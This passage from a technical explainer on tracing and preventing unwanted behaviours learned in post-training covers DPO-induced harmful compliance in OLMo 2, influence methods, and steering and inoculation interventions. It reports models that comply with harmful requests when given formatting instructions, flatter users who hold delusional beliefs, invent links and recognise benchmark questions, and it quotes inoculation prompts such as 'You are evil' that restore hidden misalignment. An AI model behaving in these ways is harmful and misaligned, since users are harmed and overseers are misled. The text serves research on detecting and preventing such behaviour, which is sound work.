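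The average effect was much smaller. The researchers took 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The SFT model's rate of harmful responses was close to zero, and the DPO model's was 7.63%. In OLMo 2 32B, the rate after DPO was about 25%.

Nobody added this behaviour deliberately. The developers built the 378,341 preference pairs by collecting responses from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. GPT-4o may sometimes have graded a refusal below a harmful answer that followed the formatting instruction.

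### Comparing a behaviour with a preference pair

Xiao and Aranguri represent both the behaviour and each preference pair as a difference between activations. Let a(p, r) be the average activation at one layer, over the tokens of response r, when the SFT model reads prompt p followed by r. Then

behaviour: b = a(p, DPO model's response) − a(p, SFT model's response)

preference pair: d = a(q, chosen response) − a(q, rejected response)

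where q is the prompt of the pair. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between d and b. The SFT model computes all four activations, which avoids comparing activations from two different models.

To calculate b, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that got a harmful response only from the DPO model and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the differences for these requests at layer 20, one of the two layers where steering worked best.

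The DPO update rule given earlier helps explain why this comparison might work. With fixed features and a linear readout, training on a pair changes the weights in proportion to d, so the model's preference for the new response over the old one changes in proportion to the dot product d · b. Cosine similarity discards the lengths of the two vectors, which matter in this rule. If b is (3, 1), pairs with d = (6, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.2) both have a cosine similarity of 1 with b, although the first changes the preference ten times as much.

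Adding b to the SFT model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, and hardly changed it on requests without one. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that b captures this particular behaviour and not harmfulness in general. But b could produce the same result by making the model more compliant in general, if the formatting instruction had already brought the model closer to complying. For example, if the log-odds of compliance were −8 without the instruction and −6 with it, adding 5 to both would raise the probability of compliance to 5% without the instruction and 27% with it.

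The pairs at the two ends of the ranking also suggest that the vector may mainly separate compliance from refusal. In one of the highest-ranked pairs that Goodfire describes, the request was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. In one of the lowest-ranked, the request was for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the chosen response refused.

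### Retraining on altered preference data

The researchers either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped the chosen and rejected responses in them, then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared their ranking with two others. LESS, a gradient-based method, ranks examples higher when their updates resemble an update towards the harmful behaviour. The judge ranking uses GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the chosen response is than the rejected one. The table shows the rate of harmful responses after retraining, which was 7.63% with the original data.

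| Change to the data | Activation ranking | LESS | Judge | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 5.13% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 6.78% |
| Remove 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 8.18% |
| Remove 30,000 | 2.86% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 6.67% |
| Swap 3,000 | 6.38% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 7.68% |
| Swap 12,000 | 6.33% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 5.16% |
| Swap 30,000 | 1.66% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs had little effect, so the removal result is strong evidence that the highest-ranked pairs helped to cause the behaviour. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs, however, cut the behaviour by 35%, to a rate of 4.96%, so the ranking accounts for only part of the 78% reduction. Swapping the highest-ranked pairs gave a rate two thirds lower than swapping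 random ones.

The evidence that activations rank pairs better than gradients do is weaker. LESS, a gradient-based method, did better when 3,000 pairs were removed and much better when 12,000 were swapped. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so differences of about a percentage point between methods may mean little. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs.

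Removing the 30,000 pairs barely changed scores for school-level mathematics and instruction-following. Refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, but removing random pairs also raised them to 8.8%. Swapping labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe prompts to 11.2%. Swapping random labels had almost the same side effects, so these effects probably came from wrong labels in general.

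Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The first two figures exclude the search for the 150 requests that define the behaviour, which both methods need. That search involves sampling 100 responses per request from each of two models, for 8,000 requests with and without a formatting instruction. This produces 3.2 million responses to rate, whereas the judge needed only about 757,000 ratings to rank the entire dataset. The activation method is therefore cheap mainly for someone who already has examples of the behaviour.

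Xiao and Aranguri also tried to identify which of the 20 source models had supplied the harmful examples. They looked for models with an unusually large share of their chosen responses among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, and removed every pair with a response from any of the top four. When they picked the four models using the same ranking as before, the rate fell to 2.33%. When they instead scored each pair by its best match among the 150 behaviour vectors, they got a slightly different four, and the rate fell to 1.17%. The paper rounds this second result to a reduction of 85%, and Goodfire's post gives 84%.

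This larger reduction doesn't show that filtering by source is more precise. The four models had supplied the chosen response in 92,622 pairs, so the researchers removed at least a quarter of the dataset, compared with 8% when they removed 30,000 pairs. Between 1.1% and 1.5% of each model's chosen responses were among the highest-ranked pairs, compared with the 0.8% expected if those pairs were spread evenly. Removing a similar number of pairs from four other models would show how much of the reduction depended on which models were removed.

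Retraining can identify data that caused a behaviour, but not the feature involved. The flagged pairs may have tied the formatting instruction to compliance, or they may have weakened refusal generally, so that the instruction was enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Researchers could test this by ablating the feature for formatting instructions in the original DPO model and in one retrained without the flagged pairs. If the pairs created the binding, ablation should restore many refusals in the original model but have little effect on the log-odds of refusal in the retrained one.

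### Predicting changes before training

The same vectors can help researchers look for unexpected behaviours. Xiao and Aranguri compared random prompts with random preference pairs and grouped those with similar scores. The groups suggested that training had increased the use of bold text, the length of replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. Separate tests confirmed the changes in formatting and length. But Goodfire does not claim that this technique alone would have revealed the compliance triggered by formatting instructions. The researchers had first noticed it in the conversation data, where many prompts had the same unusual format.

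Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict all the main effects of a preference dataset at once. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT part of Dolci, the open dataset behind OLMo 3, and fitted an SAE to the resulting model. They then grouped SAE features that tend to fire together and measured how much more often each group fired on chosen responses than on rejected ones. Where a group fired more often on the chosen responses in some part of the dataset, they predicted that DPO would strengthen it there.

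To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO, gave Dolci prompts to the models from before and after this training, and measured how often each group of features fired on the responses. The predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9, meaning that a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for 90% of how much the observed changes varied across feature groups.

A few large changes can dominate R². Suppose the method predicts that one of ten groups of features will rise by 10 and that the others won't change. The first does rise by 10, but four of the others rise by 1 and four fall by 1. R² is 0.92, although the method missed eight of the nine changes. R² also ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still score 1. Since the same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements, changes it can't represent don't lower the score.

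Predictions about how responses would change on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Goodfire's announcement of this work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents the 0.9 as the accuracy with which the company can predict which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress. The paper's test supports a narrower claim about the average use of feature groups on prompts from the training set.

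The method did uncover some real and surprising behaviours. After DPO, the model flattered users more when they proposed nonsensical physics, invented more links in reply to sensitive questions, wrote more objectionable fan fiction and more often recognised which benchmark a question came from. The researchers presented these as striking examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the method's predictions fail.

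In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values that OLMo 3 7B Instruct expresses, without doing any training. They calculated the dot product of each preference pair's activation difference with a direction for each value. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. However, most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse, and they think their method was probably just detecting this drop in refusals.

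A single factor can make many predictions succeed. Suppose the expression of four values in a model depends on refusing, with strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the model's tendency to refuse falls by one unit, the values change by −3, −2, −1 and 0. A method that detects only the fall in refusals would rank all four changes perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues' feature groups may also share factors, such as a general preference for heavy formatting, so their R² shouldn't be read as the result of many independent tests.

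### Why opposing examples did not prevail

The researchers who studied OLMo 3's values raise a more basic objection to ranking examples, which is that some example will rank highest whatever the model learned. After DPO, the model was more willing to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed to be experiencing psychosis. The highest-ranked pair favoured a compliant response, which seems to explain the change. But the lowest-ranked pair favoured a refusal, and the ranking does not explain why the model learned from the highest-ranked pair and not the lowest.

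Under the linear rule, the outcome depends on the sum over all pairs. If 1,000 pairs each push towards compliance by 0.5 and 900 each push away from it by 0.5, the total is +50. With 1,100 opposing pairs, the total is −50, but the top of the ranking looks the same. Retraining without the highest-ranked pairs can show that they mattered, but not why they outweighed the opposing ones.

Even the sum can mislead, because a preference pair doesn't show what the model itself would have written. In one dataset the same researchers used, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, yet training on it with DPO made OLMo 3 less safe. They attribute this to the chosen responses still being much less safe than the model's usual answers.

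In OLMo 2, the opposing examples may have prevailed on only some prompts. If formatting instructions are more common in pairs that favour compliance than in pairs that favour refusal, DPO can fit both sets by tying the instructions to compliance and leaving plain requests tied to refusal, which would match the observed behaviour. To test this, researchers could retrain once without some of the compliance-favouring pairs that contain formatting instructions, retrain again without an equal number that lack them, and compare how much each removal reduces the behaviour.

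### Gradient-based influence estimates

An *influence function* estimates how the trained model would differ if one example had counted slightly more. For a training example z with loss L(z) and a measurable behaviour φ, the estimate is

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and H is the curvature matrix of the loss. The negative gradient of L(z) is the direction in which the example pushes the weights, and ∇φ describes how the behaviour responds to them. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives more importance to directions in which the loss is flat, because a small persistent push can move the weights a long way there. In the earlier example with harmfulness and the request feature, it weights the slow mode about 119 times as heavily as the fast one.

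If φ is the loss on one answer, the highest-ranked examples often share that answer's wording or incidental subject matter. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) therefore replace φ with the activation of a feature, v · a, where v is the feature's direction and a is the activation at some layer. For one answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions picked out training text about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out text about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

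They also derive faster methods from this one. Dropping H and the other terms that depend on the weights leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss at that layer. They approximate this by subtracting the activation for the model's own response from the activation for the training response, then projecting the difference onto v. The fastest version leaves out the model's own response, so it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing because the model already answers that way.

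To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as incorrect medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed some and retrained. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the others better than ordinary influence functions did. The faster methods were competitive when the training subject resembled the behaviour being tested, but did much worse when it did not. When the harmful examples were mistakes in school mathematics, the fastest method sometimes failed to find them at all.

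| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Projection of the training response | 57 seconds |
| Projection of the difference from the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The two slower times do not include calculating the inverse curvature matrix. On a real dataset of human-written conversations, the fastest method also gave the best result. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, so this result is better evidence that the method saves data than that it prevents serious misbehaviour.

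These findings may explain why activations did fairly well on OLMo 2. The responsible pairs showed a model complying with harmful requests, which closely resembles the behaviour in the test. Tracing malicious advice back to arithmetic mistakes is harder because the examples do not look like the behaviour they cause.

Concept Influence can miss training examples that bind a feature to a behaviour. A feature's activation at one layer depends only on the weights up to that layer, so an example that changes only how later layers use the feature has no influence on that activation, even if it makes the feature control refusal. To include such changes, φ would have to be the feature's effect on the output, such as the drop in the refusal score when the feature is ablated.

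A small set of responsible examples may not exist either. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. If a binding comes from thousands of examples that all have the same effect, removing any hundred of them changes little. Filtering may work better for a binding that comes from only some of the data, such as complying when a formatting instruction is present.

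### Changing what fine-tuning can strengthen

Researchers can also leave the data alone and intervene on a feature during training. Bhalla and colleagues describe several such methods as ways of "explaining away" a concept. Their starting point is the ideal result of training with a reward r and a penalty β for moving away from the starting model π₀:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π* is the trained model's probability of response y to prompt x. If a temporary intervention already makes responses with the unwanted concept more probable, training tends to change the weights less in that direction. The researchers remove the intervention after training, so it no longer raises the probability of those responses.

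The earlier reckless-speaker example shows how the interventions differ. In that example, each unit of the feature adds 1 to the insecure-code score and 2 to the crime score. Suppose training continues until the code score has risen by 1.5 and uses the feature whenever possible. The last two columns give the scores after the researchers remove the intervention.

| Intervention during training | What training changes | Code score | Crime score |
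|---|---|---|---|
| None | the feature rises by 1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Ablate the feature | another feature gains an effect on code | +1.5 | 0 |
| Add 1.5 units of the feature | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Use a prompt that raises the feature by 1.5 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1.5 units of the feature | the feature rises by 3 | +3 | +6 |

In real training, an intervention rarely supplies everything the examples require, so the model still learns something from them.

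Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. Throughout fine-tuning, the method replaces each activation h with h − (h · v)v, where v is a unit vector in the concept's direction. Later layers cannot learn to rely on the feature because it is always zero. If the model still learns the intended task but not the broad behaviour, the task did not need the feature and the broad behaviour probably did. This result would be good evidence about how the binding forms, provided that ablating other directions of similar strength worked less well.

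The main risk is that the task also depends on the feature, as it apparently did when Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions. The model can also learn a substitute that overlaps only slightly with the ablated direction.

**Steering towards a trait.** A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers can obtain one automatically from a description of the trait, by subtracting the average activation on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. To keep a model from learning the trait, they can use *preventative steering*, which adds this vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights do not have to.

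The last row of the table may explain why steering away from the persona backfired for Drake and Eberstadt. When training has to overcome the steering, it strengthens the persona more, and the excess remains once the steering is removed.

Successful preventative steering suggests that the model already had a readout from the trait to the trained responses, since adding the trait would not otherwise make those responses more likely. It does not prove that ordinary fine-tuning would have used the same feature. Steering also reduces the error that drives all other updates on the same example, so researchers need to check that the model still learns the intended task.

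Bhalla and colleagues tested steering in a controlled setting and on real data. They first planted traits, such as cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to one set of test prompts. Steering, inoculation prompting and a correction to the reward all substantially reduced the planted traits. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness.

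Steering was less successful on a real side effect of Dolci, which made several models refuse fewer harmful requests. When the researchers steered on the chosen responses during DPO, the refusal direction lost some of its ability to cause refusals. The loss was smaller but still present when they recalculated the direction from the trained model, so rotation cannot fully explain it. Training had apparently offset the steering by weakening the readout. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better.

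Correcting the reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This method subtracts λs from the reward, where s measures how strongly a response expresses a concept and λ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, this gives less weight to pairs that the concept already explains and more to pairs that go against it. If λ is 1 and the chosen response expresses the concept by 2 units more than the rejected one, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the difference is reversed, the weight rises to 0.88. Adding λs instead of subtracting it strengthens the concept, which is how the researchers increased refusals.

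The side effects of an intervention depended on how separate the target concept was from others. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting habit, such as bold text or emoji, most methods reduced the others too. SAE features were more selective but suppressed the intended habit less. Of the four behaviours that their prompt-specific predictions had uncovered, even the best intervention produced a statistically reliable reduction in only one, invented links.

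Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples. Training can then tie malicious answers to that instruction instead of teaching the model to give them everywhere. The researchers leave the instruction out when they use the model. The method had worked on the planted traits, but Bhalla and colleagues got no consistent improvement from it when they tried to restore refusals after training on Dolci.

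*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code very rarely showed broad misalignment by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back. That result alone is weak evidence of a hidden binding, since the instruction calls for bad behaviour and might affect the original model too. The instruction "You write secure code" also brought out some misalignment, which is stronger evidence because it calls for nothing harmful.

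Inoculation can therefore leave a binding in place but limit when it operates. Testing only with the default prompt would suggest that the binding never formed. To find out what training changed, researchers could ablate the persona feature in the original and inoculated models under the same set of instructions. If the feature has the same effect per unit in both models but fires on more instructions in the inoculated one, training has changed when it fires but not its readout.
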